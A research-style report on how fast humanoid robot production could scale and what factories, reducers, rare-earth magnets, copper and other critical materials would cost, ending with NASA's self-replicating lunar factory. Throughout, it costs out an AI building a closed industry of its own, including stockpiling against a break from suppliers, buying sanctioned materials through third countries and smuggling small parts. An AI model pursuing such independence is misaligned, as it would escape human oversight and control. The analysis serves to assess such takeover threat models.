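*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged "robot dogs") and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months for humanoids, every ten months for quadrupeds and every eight years for arms. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

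So far, 2026 fits the trend. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year, 43.1 percent of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies about 22,500 were shipped worldwide in those six months, more than in all of 2025. If shipments double in the second half, the year's total will be about 67,500, close to the 64,000 the trend predicts.

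Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reports that Tesla increased production of its Optimus robots from a few dozen a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. At 300 a week, Tesla would nearly match the world's 2025 output of humanoid robots. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing and training. The ones in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

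Tesla designed its line in Fremont, California, to make a million robots a year. Most of the line is in place, but Elon Musk said in October that reaching that rate would take at least another year because parts of the design are still changing (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). His target dates tend to move later. In June, Huxiu's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了？* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the expected start of mass production. By December, Musk was saying that large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

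Humanoid robot prices vary widely. The Chinese company Unitree, which shipped the most humanoids in 2025, sells its small R1 from 29,900 yuan, or about $4,300 at 6.9 yuan to the dollar (叶, 2026, *宇树科技IPO跑出“光速” 刷新科创板审核纪录*). Its mid-sized G1 starts at about $12,000. Unitree earned 868 million yuan from 5,215 humanoids in 2025, an average of about $24,000 each (陈, 2026, *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事*). The American company Agility Robotics has orders for about 1,000 of its next Digit robots, worth more than $300 million over several years. This works out to about $300,000 per robot, though the contracts probably include software and service. Agility shipped about 150 robots in 2025.

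Unitree kept 63 percent of its humanoid revenue as gross profit in 2025 (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*), which leaves a cost of about $8,900 per robot. Huxiu gives a cost of $9,000 for the first nine months of that year.

These are not yet the prices of robots that can replace workers. In October 2026, Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) found that customers still used Unitree's robots mainly for shows and research, and had not put them into production work on a large scale.

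### What a robot factory costs

Tesla has not published the cost of its Optimus lines. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans an American factory for 30,000 robots a year, but has disclosed its cost only as part of a $26 billion package that also includes a steel mill. The best disclosed figure is in Unitree's prospectus (宇树科技, *招股说明书*, 2026), which budgets 624 million yuan, about $90 million, for a new manufacturing base. Unitree will spend the money on automated assembly lines, precision inspection instruments and automated warehouses, according to an English translation of the filing (Unitree, 2026).

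The base would cost $4,500 per robot of yearly capacity if it made 20,000 humanoids a year, the top of the range Unitree projected for its 2026 shipments, and $900 if it made 100,000.

Unitree's long-term assets, which include equipment and leased buildings, came to about $143 million at the end of 2025. That year it made 5,716 humanoids and sold about 23,000 quadrupeds, so it had at most about $5,000 of plant per robot. Humanoids probably need more than average, because they cost five times as much to make as quadrupeds. Unitree has little heavy machinery because it buys many of its parts and hires contractors for most of the assembly. The contract labor cost only about $340 per robot.

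Car plants suggest a similar figure. Denain and Rivière started from Agility's Oregon factory, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assumed it would reach 60 percent of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year. A new car plant typically costs $1–2 billion and makes 250,000 cars a year, which is $4,000–8,000 per car of annual capacity. A robot factory with the same output per square foot should cost no more per robot of annual capacity, since it needs no paint shop or giant presses.

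However, the comparison depends on Agility's target. Its factory currently makes 150–500 robots a year, so its output per square foot is less than a tenth of what Denain and Rivière assume.

A fair estimate is therefore $5,000 per robot of yearly capacity, with a range of $1,000–8,000. A factory that makes a million robots a year would cost about $5 billion, a sixth of the cost of the reference fab.

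At 0.09 robots per square foot a year, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, equal to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Making a million a year would require two. Denain and Rivière estimate that the 20 factories would need 40,000 workers to build them and then 40,000–120,000 to run them. At the same ratio, making a million robots a year would require 4,000–12,000 operators. If robots did this work at human speed, it would occupy about 1 percent of the fleet.

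Robot factories are quick to build compared with chip factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. They expect that converting a car plant could cut the Western time to six to ten months. Tesla is building a factory in Texas that is intended to eventually make ten million robots a year. Construction began at the end of March 2026, and most of the main steel frame was up by September, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026).

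### Reducers and other parts

An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, or turning force, while a robot's knee has to turn slowly with enough torque to hold up the robot's body. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that lowers the speed and raises the torque. With a 50:1 reducer, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-meter turns the joint 60 times a minute with a little under 50 newton-meters, after friction.

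The gears have to fit tightly. If the reducer in a shoulder has a tenth of a degree of slack, the end of a 70-centimeter arm can move by more than a millimeter.

Humanoids typically have 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, are strong enough for the thighs. Cycloidal reducers, in which a disc wobbles inside a ring of pins, are common in elbows. Wrists and fingers have little room, so they use strain wave gears, in which a thin, flexible toothed cup turns inside a rigid ring with two more teeth than the cup. Each turn of the motor shifts the cup by only two teeth.

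To find which part would run out first, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one humanoid. For example, suppliers make about three million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so they make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids per year that world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
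| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Encoders (sensors that measure joint angles) | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not run short even at much higher output. Suppliers already make seven billion cameras a year.

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. It assumes that humanoids get every reducer, although robot arms and other machines need them too. It also assumes a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands. The hands of Tesla's robot contain dozens of small motors, and if other makers copied them, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

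But it is much easier to make more reducers than more EUV mirrors. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometers rather than nanometers and do not need clean rooms. Unitree designs its own reducers and motors. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

### How many robots the world could make by 2030

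Denain and Rivière's forecast assumes that humanoids suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is almost unlimited. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of rapid growth. They consider a rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck with reducers, and probably simpler hands.

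A second forecast, of 10–30 million robots a year, is based on how much past surges in demand, mostly in wartime, accelerated production. The lower forecast is more convincing because it accounts for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of parts.

Both forecasts assume that humans manage the expansion, and neither includes robots that help build more robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to speed up production only after the first few waves. The bigger uncertainty is whether the robots will become useful by the end of 2027. If they do, producing the reference base's million robots would take four to eight months of world output at the "clearly achievable" rate. At the early 2026 rate, it would take 22 years.

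### The bill for a million robots

An AI that owns its sites could buy robots and pay only their price. To make them itself, it would also need an assembly plant and parts factories. The table shows the cost of building a million robots in one year at three unit prices, assuming that parts make up 70 percent of a robot's cost and that suppliers must invest a dollar in plant for each dollar of yearly sales, the ratio used earlier for ASML's suppliers.

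| | $10,000 each | $30,000 each | $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million robots | $10 billion | $30 billion | $100 billion |
| Assembly plant | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Parts plants | $7 billion | $21 billion | $70 billion |
| Total capital cost | $22 billion | $56 billion | $175 billion |
| Yearly replacement, five-year life | $2 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| Yearly replacement, one-year life | $10 billion | $30 billion | $100 billion |

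The lowest price is close to what Unitree spends to make a humanoid today. The middle price allows for a bigger, stronger robot made in large numbers, and the highest allows for one with expensive hands. The totals are slightly too high, because a robot's unit price already includes some of the cost of the plants that made it.

An owner who could wait would need much less factory capacity. If the robots lasted five years, a factory making 200,000 a year could build the fleet in five years and then maintain it indefinitely. At $30,000 per robot, the total cost would fall from $56 billion to about $35 billion.

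Nobody knows whether a five-year lifespan is realistic. Unitree warns in its prospectus that the durability of general-purpose robots hasn't been tested on a large scale. Musk listed reliability among the problems Tesla still has to solve, including making sure that an Optimus doesn't wear out after a month. A car that lasts 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour runs for 5,000 hours, and a robot that never stopped would pass that in seven months. Robot arms in car plants often work for a decade or more, but they repeat the same movements, rarely hit anything and don't have to carry their own weight.

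### Robots that break every week

Lee's objection in Cotra and Lee is about repair as much as manufacturing. He imagines a robot that works for only a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. He thinks such a robot would not be economically viable, however many a company could make. Coefficient Giving lists as an open question when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance.

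If the owner scrapped each robot after a week, a fleet of a million would use up 52 million robots a year. At $30,000 each, that would cost about $1.6 trillion, and no factory now planned could make that many.

Repairing the elbow is far cheaper. If the new motor and reducer cost $300 and take two hours to fit, the 52 million repairs a year would require $15.6 billion of parts and 104 million hours of labor. That labor would keep only about 12,000 robots busy, a little over 1 percent of the fleet. Getting enough parts would be harder. The world makes about 17 million precision reducers a year, and this fleet would need three times as many just to repair elbows.

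Lee's objection therefore holds for a million robots that break every week. It is much weaker if they break less often. If each robot broke twice a year, the same kind of repair would cost $600 million a year and use two million reducers. The objection is also weaker for a small fleet. Lee concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down weekly. That would take 52,000 reducers a year, about 0.3 percent of world output.

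Robot hands may be harder to keep working than elbows. Musk says that fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as human skin does. Cotra asked whether $100 million would be enough to develop a great hand, or whether engineers don't know how to make one. Lee thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if the world's machines had bigger knobs. An AI could design new plants for such robots, but it would have to modify any existing plants it took over.

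### Humanoids or specialized machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that humanoids are the wrong machines for factories. He considers them needlessly expensive, clumsy and slow, and cites a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training. Simpler machines that repeat one motion very fast already do most factory work.

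His example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, each making whole products, or a chain of 1,000 devices that each perform one motion and pass the product on. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products for the same money.

The advantage depends on needing a great many products. Suppose a humanoid costs $30,000 and takes two seconds per motion. Working nonstop, it makes about 16,000 products a year. The chain of devices costs $300,000 and makes 158 million a year. An owner who needed fewer than about 158,000 products a year would spend less by buying humanoids instead. If designing and debugging the chain cost another $3 million, the break-even point would rise to 110 humanoids, or about 1.7 million products a year.

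A closed industry built around one gigawatt of data centers would be above that point for screws, bearings and solar cells, but below it for many other products, since it would need only 100,000 new AI chips a year and far fewer pumps, transformers or lithography machines. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger for a large industry than for the smallest one that could survive alone.

AI could also make specialized machines worthwhile at lower volumes. Drexler expects it to take over much of their design, which is now a costly bottleneck. He cites a Chinese company developing a chess-playing robot. Its arm would have pushed the price to around $40,000, but the company says AI-assisted engineering brought the cost down to $1,000.

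Drexler sees a role for humanoids in places built for people and in jobs that require improvisation. He also thinks that assembling one-off production machines requires humanlike adaptability, but considers this less important because it happens rarely. In an industry without people, machines would still have to do this assembly and make repairs. Lee notes that simple robots bolted to the floor still need a person to bring them parts.

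If specialized machines did 90% of the work planned for the million humanoids, the owner would need only 100,000 humanoids, which would cost $3 billion instead of $30 billion. The specialized machines would add some cost, but the prices of the fab and other plants in the reference base already include most of them. The remaining robots might not need legs or humanlike hands. Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Wheeled robots with arms and such grippers could do much of the work in a building with flat floors, and each would need far fewer reducers than a humanoid.

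## Mines and refineries for critical materials

An AI that could buy the copper, steel, aluminum, silicon and magnets in the reference base would pay about $1.1 billion at 2026 prices, roughly 1 percent of the price of the data center, fab and robots. A closed industry would have to build dozens of plants to produce these materials, for perhaps $10–80 billion. The plants cost far more than the materials because an ordinary mine or refinery makes many times what such a small industry needs.

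### From ore to magnet in California and Texas

The motors in a robot's joints have to be small and strong, so they need powerful magnets. The strongest contain neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), two of the 17 chemically similar metals called rare earths. Small amounts of two heavier rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets from weakening in a hot motor. China makes nearly all of these magnets. The United States is trying to rebuild its own supply, mainly through MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California.

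The ore at Mountain Pass is rich, with about 8 percent rare earths. Even a high-grade deposit usually has less than 10 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Machines crush the ore and mix it with water, and air bubbles carry the rare-earth mineral to the surface. The resulting concentrate is about 60 percent rare earths.

Separating the concentrate into individual elements is harder. The refinery roasts it, dissolves it in acid and mixes the solution with an oily liquid that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others. Suppose each mixing tank shifts the ratio of two neighboring elements by a factor of 1.5. To make both 99.9 percent pure, the line of tanks has to shift the ratio from 1:1,000 at one end to 1,000:1 at the other, a factor of a million. That takes at least 34 tanks (log 1,000,000 ÷ log 1.5), and a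 refinery that separates many elements uses hundreds. MP avoids some of this work by leaving neodymium and praseodymium together, since the magnets use both.

The separated elements leave the refinery as oxides. An electric current turns them into metal in a bath of molten salt, and furnaces melt the metal with iron and boron. Mills grind the alloy into a powder, a press lines up the grains in a magnetic field, and an oven fuses them into a solid magnet.

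| Plant | Yearly capacity | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Pass mine and main refinery | 51,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in concentrate, and about 5,400 tonnes of refined NdPr | About $1.5 billion | Rebuilt 2011–2014, refining restarted 2023 |
| Heavy rare-earth refinery, Mountain Pass | 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium | $150 million loan | About 15 months from loan to production |
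| Independence magnet plant, Fort Worth | About 3,000 tonnes of magnets once expanded | Part of a $700 million program | 2022–2026 |
| 10X magnet plant, Northlake, Texas | About 7,000 tonnes of magnets | Over $1.25 billion | 2026–2028 |

The $1.5 billion is roughly what the mine's previous owner, Molycorp, spent on it. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, and MP's founders bought the site two years later for about $20 million. Building the whole chain from scratch to make about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year would cost at least $3.5 billion.

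In July 2025 the U.S. Defense Department agreed to support much of this. Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public Private Partnership with the Department of Defense* (2025) lists the department's purchase of $400 million of new MP stock, its $150 million loan for the heavy rare-earth refinery, and $1 billion from two banks for 10X. The department also promised to buy 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year for ten years, according to the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that the department guaranteed MP a price of $110 per kilogram of NdPr for the same period.

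NdPr then sold for less than $60 in China, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. At that price, the guarantee would cost the government about $270 million a year on 5,400 tonnes. Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025) quotes MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, as saying that most rival projects "simply will not work at virtually any price." Litinsky has an interest in discouraging rivals, but Molycorp's bankruptcy supports his point.

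By late 2026 most of the chain was working. MP refined 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter, 41 percent more than a year earlier, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). The market price had risen to about $100, so the guarantee cost the government much less. MP expected to ship its first saleable magnets to General Motors and begin commercial production of dysprosium and terbium in the fourth quarter. Griffin also reports the chief operating officer's warning that a minor disruption in a separation line can have effects lasting weeks.

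### Why ore was not enough

In 2022 the United States mined 42,500 tonnes of rare earths but produced only 95 tonnes of refined compounds and metals, according to *Rare Earths*, a chapter of the U.S. Geological Survey's yearly minerals report (Johnston, 2026). It exported nearly all the rest, mostly to China, and bought back refined products. In 2025 American plants made 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals, but the country still imported two-thirds of what it used.

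China's share of the supply chain for rare earth magnets rises at each stage. In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to find magnets, and some temporarily closed factories. Mines in California and Australia were still producing ore, but too few plants outside China could turn it into magnets. China announced wider controls that October and suspended them a month later for one year.

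Refineries are hard to replicate outside China partly because few companies elsewhere make the equipment. Only one supplier outside China sells machines for spreading dysprosium or terbium along the edges of a magnet's grains. Its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Critical mineral refineries generally cost from 20 percent to over 150 percent more to build outside the leading country.

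The IEA expects existing and planned projects to meet about half of the demand outside China for mined material in 2035, a quarter for refined material, and less than a fifth for magnets. It estimates that closing the gap would cost $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining. That investment would supply every carmaker and wind-turbine factory outside China, so MP's chain, at about $3.5 billion, is a better guide to the cost of a small industry.

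China's controls on gallium were less effective. China required export licenses from August 2023 and banned all sales to the United States in December 2024. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) reports that American imports of gallium metal still more than doubled in 2025, although the ban was in force for most of the year. The average price rose by about 30 percent, to $580 per kilogram. The metal probably came through other countries. An AI under sanctions might buy small amounts of material in the same way, though sellers would face greater risks if governments considered the AI a threat to everyone.

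### Copper, gallium, quartz and polysilicon

A new plant for a major metal usually costs billions of dollars, while one for a minor material can cost a few hundred million. The costs below are approximate, and the aluminum smelter is only planned.

| Material | Main uses | Example | Yearly output | Capital cost | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Wiring, transformers, motors | Quellaveco mine, Peru | 300,000 tonnes | $5.5 billion | 4 years |
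| Gallium | Lasers, power chips | Metlen's project, Greece | 50 tonnes | $340 million, with more bauxite and alumina capacity | 3 years |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for molten silicon | Sibelco's expansion, North Carolina | Undisclosed | $200 million | 2 years |
| Polysilicon | Chips, solar cells | Wacker's plant, Tennessee | 20,000 tonnes | $2.5 billion | 5 years |
| Steel | Buildings, machines | Nucor's scrap-fed mill, North Carolina | 390,000 tonnes | $350 million | 3 years |
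| Aluminum | Robot frames, cooling equipment | Emirates Global Aluminium's smelter, Oklahoma | 600,000 tonnes | $4 billion | About 4 years |

A new copper mine typically takes more than 15 years to go from discovery of the ore to first production. Most of that time goes to exploration, engineering studies and permits rather than construction. Refining is usually the bottleneck for critical materials, but for copper the bottleneck is mining. Mines pay smelters a fee to process their concentrate, and the IEA reports that the annual benchmark fee fell to zero in 2026 because smelters were competing for too little concentrate. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70 percent of capacity in 2025. Under current plans, copper supply in 2035 will fall about 25 percent short of demand.

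Smaller copper plants are possible. Florence Copper in Arizona pumps weak acid through the rock to dissolve the copper underground, so it needs no smelter. It cost roughly $300 million and has a capacity of about 39,000 tonnes a year. The method only works where the rock lets liquid through.

Refineries can extract gallium as a by-product when they turn bauxite, the ore of aluminum, into alumina, the powder that aluminum smelters use. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. According to Schnebele, China produces 99 percent of the world's raw gallium. The United States uses only about 19 tonnes of gallium a year, worth $11 million at the 2025 price.

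Wafer makers melt polysilicon in a quartz crucible and slowly pull out a single crystal. Polysilicon for chips can contain no more than about one foreign atom in 100 billion. The hot silicon dissolves a little of the crucible, so impurities in the quartz end up in the crystal. Most of the quartz pure enough for this comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut down both companies' mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks, and existing stocks kept the world's fabs running.

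Chinese companies have built polysilicon plants for about a tenth of what Wacker paid per tonne of capacity, but that polysilicon is mostly for solar panels, which tolerate more impurities than chips do.

### What the reference base needs

Rough estimates of the materials in a gigawatt data center, a fab and a million robots are enough to compare with a mine's output, though no one has published a full list. A Microsoft data center near Chicago contained about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, but denser AI sites may use less. A 60-kilogram robot might contain 20 kilograms of steel, 20 of aluminum, 4 of copper and 3 of magnets. A finished wafer weighs 128 grams, and making it takes about twice that weight of polysilicon. The silicon figures cover the chips in the data center and the fab's first year of wafers.

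| Material | Data center and gas plant | Fab | Robots | Total (tonnes) | Time one example plant would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 100,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 170,000 | 5 months |
| Aluminum | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 3.5 weeks |
| Copper | 28,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 37,000 | 6.5 weeks |
| Magnets | 100 | 50 | 3,000 | 3,150 | 5 months (at 10X) |
| Polysilicon | 60 | 60 | Under 5 | 120 | 2 days |

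The steel and aluminum figures could easily be wrong by half, but that would not change the comparison, because each plant would be mostly idle after supplying the reference base once. If the robots lasted five years and everything else made of copper lasted 15, the owner would need about 3,000 tonnes of new copper a year, 1 percent of Quellaveco's output.

Solar power would raise some of these totals sharply. The larger solar farm described earlier would need about 60,000 tonnes of copper and 16,000 tonnes of polysilicon. The polysilicon is more than 130 times what the chips need, but Wacker's plant could still make it in ten months.

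The reference base's materials cost $1.1 billion at per-tonne prices of $13,000 for copper, $3,500 for aluminum, $1,000 for steel, $35,000 for polysilicon and $100,000 for magnets. The five plants that make them would cost $13.6 billion, excluding the copper smelter, alumina refinery, rare-earth mine and everything else these plants depend on. The aluminum smelter alone would use about as much electricity as the data center.

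### Buying, storing and recycling

At the levels of owned sites and own production, an AI buys refined materials from others, so it does not have to pay for mines and refineries. It could also store materials to prepare for a later break from these suppliers. Thirty years of replacements for all five materials in the table would cost about $4 billion at the same prices, nearly half of it for magnets. The silicon for thirty years of replacement chips would weigh about 350 tonnes and cost $12 million, though a solar farm would need much more silicon.

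Governments are already stockpiling on a larger scale. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries other than the main supplier would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year. In 2026 the United States announced a stockpile called Project Vault, which USGS's *Value of U.S. mineral production rose last year* (2026) says focuses on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals.

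The light-sensitive resists that fabs use for EUV lithography expire within about a year, so an independent industry would have to store the ingredients and make fresh resist. It would also need mills and foundries to turn stored metal into wire, beams and castings.

Recycling would make a stockpile last longer. The robots would wear out about 600 tonnes of magnets a year. If the industry recovered 90 percent of this, it would need only 60 tonnes of new magnets a year, and a reserve of 3,000 tonnes would last 50 years. Actual recycling rates are much lower, averaging around 10 percent for key energy minerals according to the IEA. This is partly because collecting small motors from millions of owners is expensive, a problem that a single owner of a million identical robots would not have. The industry could also recover copper from abandoned buildings. Rich countries have roughly 200 kilograms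 of copper in use per person, so a city of 185,000 people contains about as much as the reference base.

The floor therefore applies only to a closed industry, and only after its stocks and scrap run low. Such an industry would need many separate supply chains. The U.S. government's 2025 list of critical minerals has 60 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Geological Survey’s Critical Minerals List*. The list leaves out iron and includes some minerals that would be useless to machines, such as potash for fertilizer. If the industry needed 40 chains, ten at $5 billion each and 30 at $1 billion each, they would cost $80 billion in total at normal plant sizes.

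Smaller plants would lower the total cost. Chemical engineers use a rough rule that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. A copper mine with 1 percent of Quellaveco's output would therefore cost 6 percent as much (0.01^0.6), or about $350 million. Each tonne of capacity would cost six times as much, but the total would be affordable. Scaling down all 40 chains in this way would cut the total from $80 billion to $5 billion. The rule is unreliable over so large a range, and many plants would need new designs because nobody builds them that small today, so $10–20 billion is a safer guess for the smallest set.

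Some materials would not need their own supply chains because they are by-products of producing others. Replacing the reference base's aluminum would take about 5,300 tonnes a year, and the bauxite for it would contain roughly a tonne of gallium. Many other minor metals come from copper, zinc and lead smelters. But these links between industries can also spread a shortage. In 2026 a war closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries half of all seaborne sulfur. Copper, lithium, nickel and rare-earth producers all use sulfuric acid, and for some operations the acid became a bigger cost than energy, according to the IEA.

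Growth would exhaust stocks and scrap much sooner. If robot production doubled every two years and each robot lasted five, the number of robots wearing out each year would be only 18 percent of the number built (2^−2.5), so even perfect recycling would supply less than a fifth of the metal. The rest would have to come from mines, which get more expensive as they use up the best ore.

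## NASA's self-replicating lunar factory and the smallest closed industry

A closed industry could start small if it could build the rest of itself. In 1980 a NASA study team estimated that a 100-tonne factory on the Moon could make a copy of itself in a year. Nobody has built one, and the best-known attempt on Earth made about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Chips are the main obstacle, and an AI would need far better ones than the lunar factory would.

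### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. Skeptics objected that such a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using its description twice. It carries the description on a tape and moves through a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and throws it back if it isn't needed. Once it has joined all the parts, it copies the tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on. Von Neumann later proved that a mathematical version, on a grid of simple cells, could reproduce itself.

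The proof removes the logical objection but leaves the practical one, because the machine gets its parts free.

### A 100-tonne factory

The NASA team tried to replace a supply of ready-made parts with lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a design in which robots dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates the elements with acid. Other machines cast and cut the parts, and robots assemble them. The starting set of machines, or seed, would cover a disc 120 meters across.

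| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15–76 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly robots, vehicles and warehouse | 6–7 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Casting and machining equipment | 0.1–20 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The team settled on 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. A much smaller seed would also have needed a new design, since the chemical plant was already close to its minimum size. The seed would use about 1.7 megawatts of power, although estimates ranged from 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. A gigawatt data center uses almost 600 times as much as the 1.7-megawatt estimate.

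The total leaves out the plant for chips and other electronics, which the team put at 7 tonnes. Chips were much simpler in 1980, but that estimate still looks far too low, given that the laser in a single EUV machine weighs 17 tonnes.

The team assumed a one-year replication time and then checked whether the machines could keep up. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. To make them all in a year, the casting robot would have to make a mold for a new part every 30 seconds, which the team considered feasible because most parts would be simple.

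### Three ways to measure closure

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a system can make for itself. The NASA team calculated it by mass, one chemical element at a time. For each element, it worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of new machines:

soil needed = share of the element in the machines ÷ (share in the soil × share the plant can extract)

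If the machines were half iron and 1 percent copper, each kilogram of them would require about 4 kilograms of lunar soil for the iron and about 750 kilograms for the copper. The soil is 13.2 percent iron, and the team assumed that the plant could extract 93 percent of it (0.5 ÷ (0.132 × 0.93)), but copper makes up only 14 parts per million. A factory that processed 40 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machines would get all its iron but only 5 percent of its copper. Its closure would still be 99 percent by mass, even though it could not make most of its wiring. The team's design uses aluminum wire instead.

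A factory that uses only common elements needs far less soil to reach full closure. The lunar factory, with 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machines, while a factory with the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984. But both would pass 90 percent closure somewhere between 2 and 14 kilograms. Closure would be easier on Earth, where an industry could mine concentrated ores and get hydrogen, the lunar factory's scarcest critical element, from water.

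Closure by number of parts is harder to establish, because each new machine may contain parts that require further machines. Suppose a factory starts with a list of 1,000 kinds of parts, and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 kinds not yet on the list. The list grows to 2,000 and stops (1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If each kind adds 0.9, the list grows to 10,000, and if each adds one or more, it never stops growing. The team did not show that its list would stop. It estimated that checking every part would take tens of thousands of hours, which was too much for a summer study but would be easy for a large group of AI agents.

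A system also needs closure of information, meaning that it can control all the work without outside help. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which a phone can now store. The software to run the factory did not exist in 1980, and the team expected its development to take two or three decades. It suggested that people on Earth could operate the machines by remote control instead.

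### Vitamin parts

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that factories could make 90–96 percent of what they needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts," because a factory needs them only in small amounts but cannot make them. Typical examples are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

These parts weigh little, but the machines that make them are often heavier and more accurate than the machines that use them. A bearing needs hardened steel balls, a grinder that makes them almost perfectly round, and gauges that detect the remaining errors. The grinder and gauges need precise parts of their own. A small factory would leave all this equipment idle most of the year. The NASA team gave a different reason that stopping at 90–95 percent closure and importing the rest might be cheaper. Past about 90 percent, the factory would have to process 10 to 1,000 times as much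 soil to get the last of its materials.

Closure measured by mass does not account for the value of the imports. The gigawatt data center and gas plant described earlier contain more than 140,000 tonnes of metal but less than 30 tonnes of silicon chips. An industry that made everything in them except the AI chips would have more than 99.9 percent closure by mass, but only about 64 percent by cost.

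Imports also grow with the industry. If a 100-tonne factory imports 4 percent of its mass, its first copy needs 4 tonnes of vitamin parts. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, and the next doubling needs about 4,100 tonnes. A supplier could therefore halt growth by cutting off these parts, though an AI might keep existing machines running for years from a stockpile, and small, light parts are easier to smuggle than steel.

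### Closing the gap in stages

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes importing the vitamin parts at first and gradually learning to make them. The plan has six generations of machines. The first weighs 7.7 tonnes, including three humanoid robots controlled by people on Earth. It makes the second generation out of poor alloys, so the new machines are cruder and 2.5 times as heavy. Later generations improve roughly as industry did after the 1700s.

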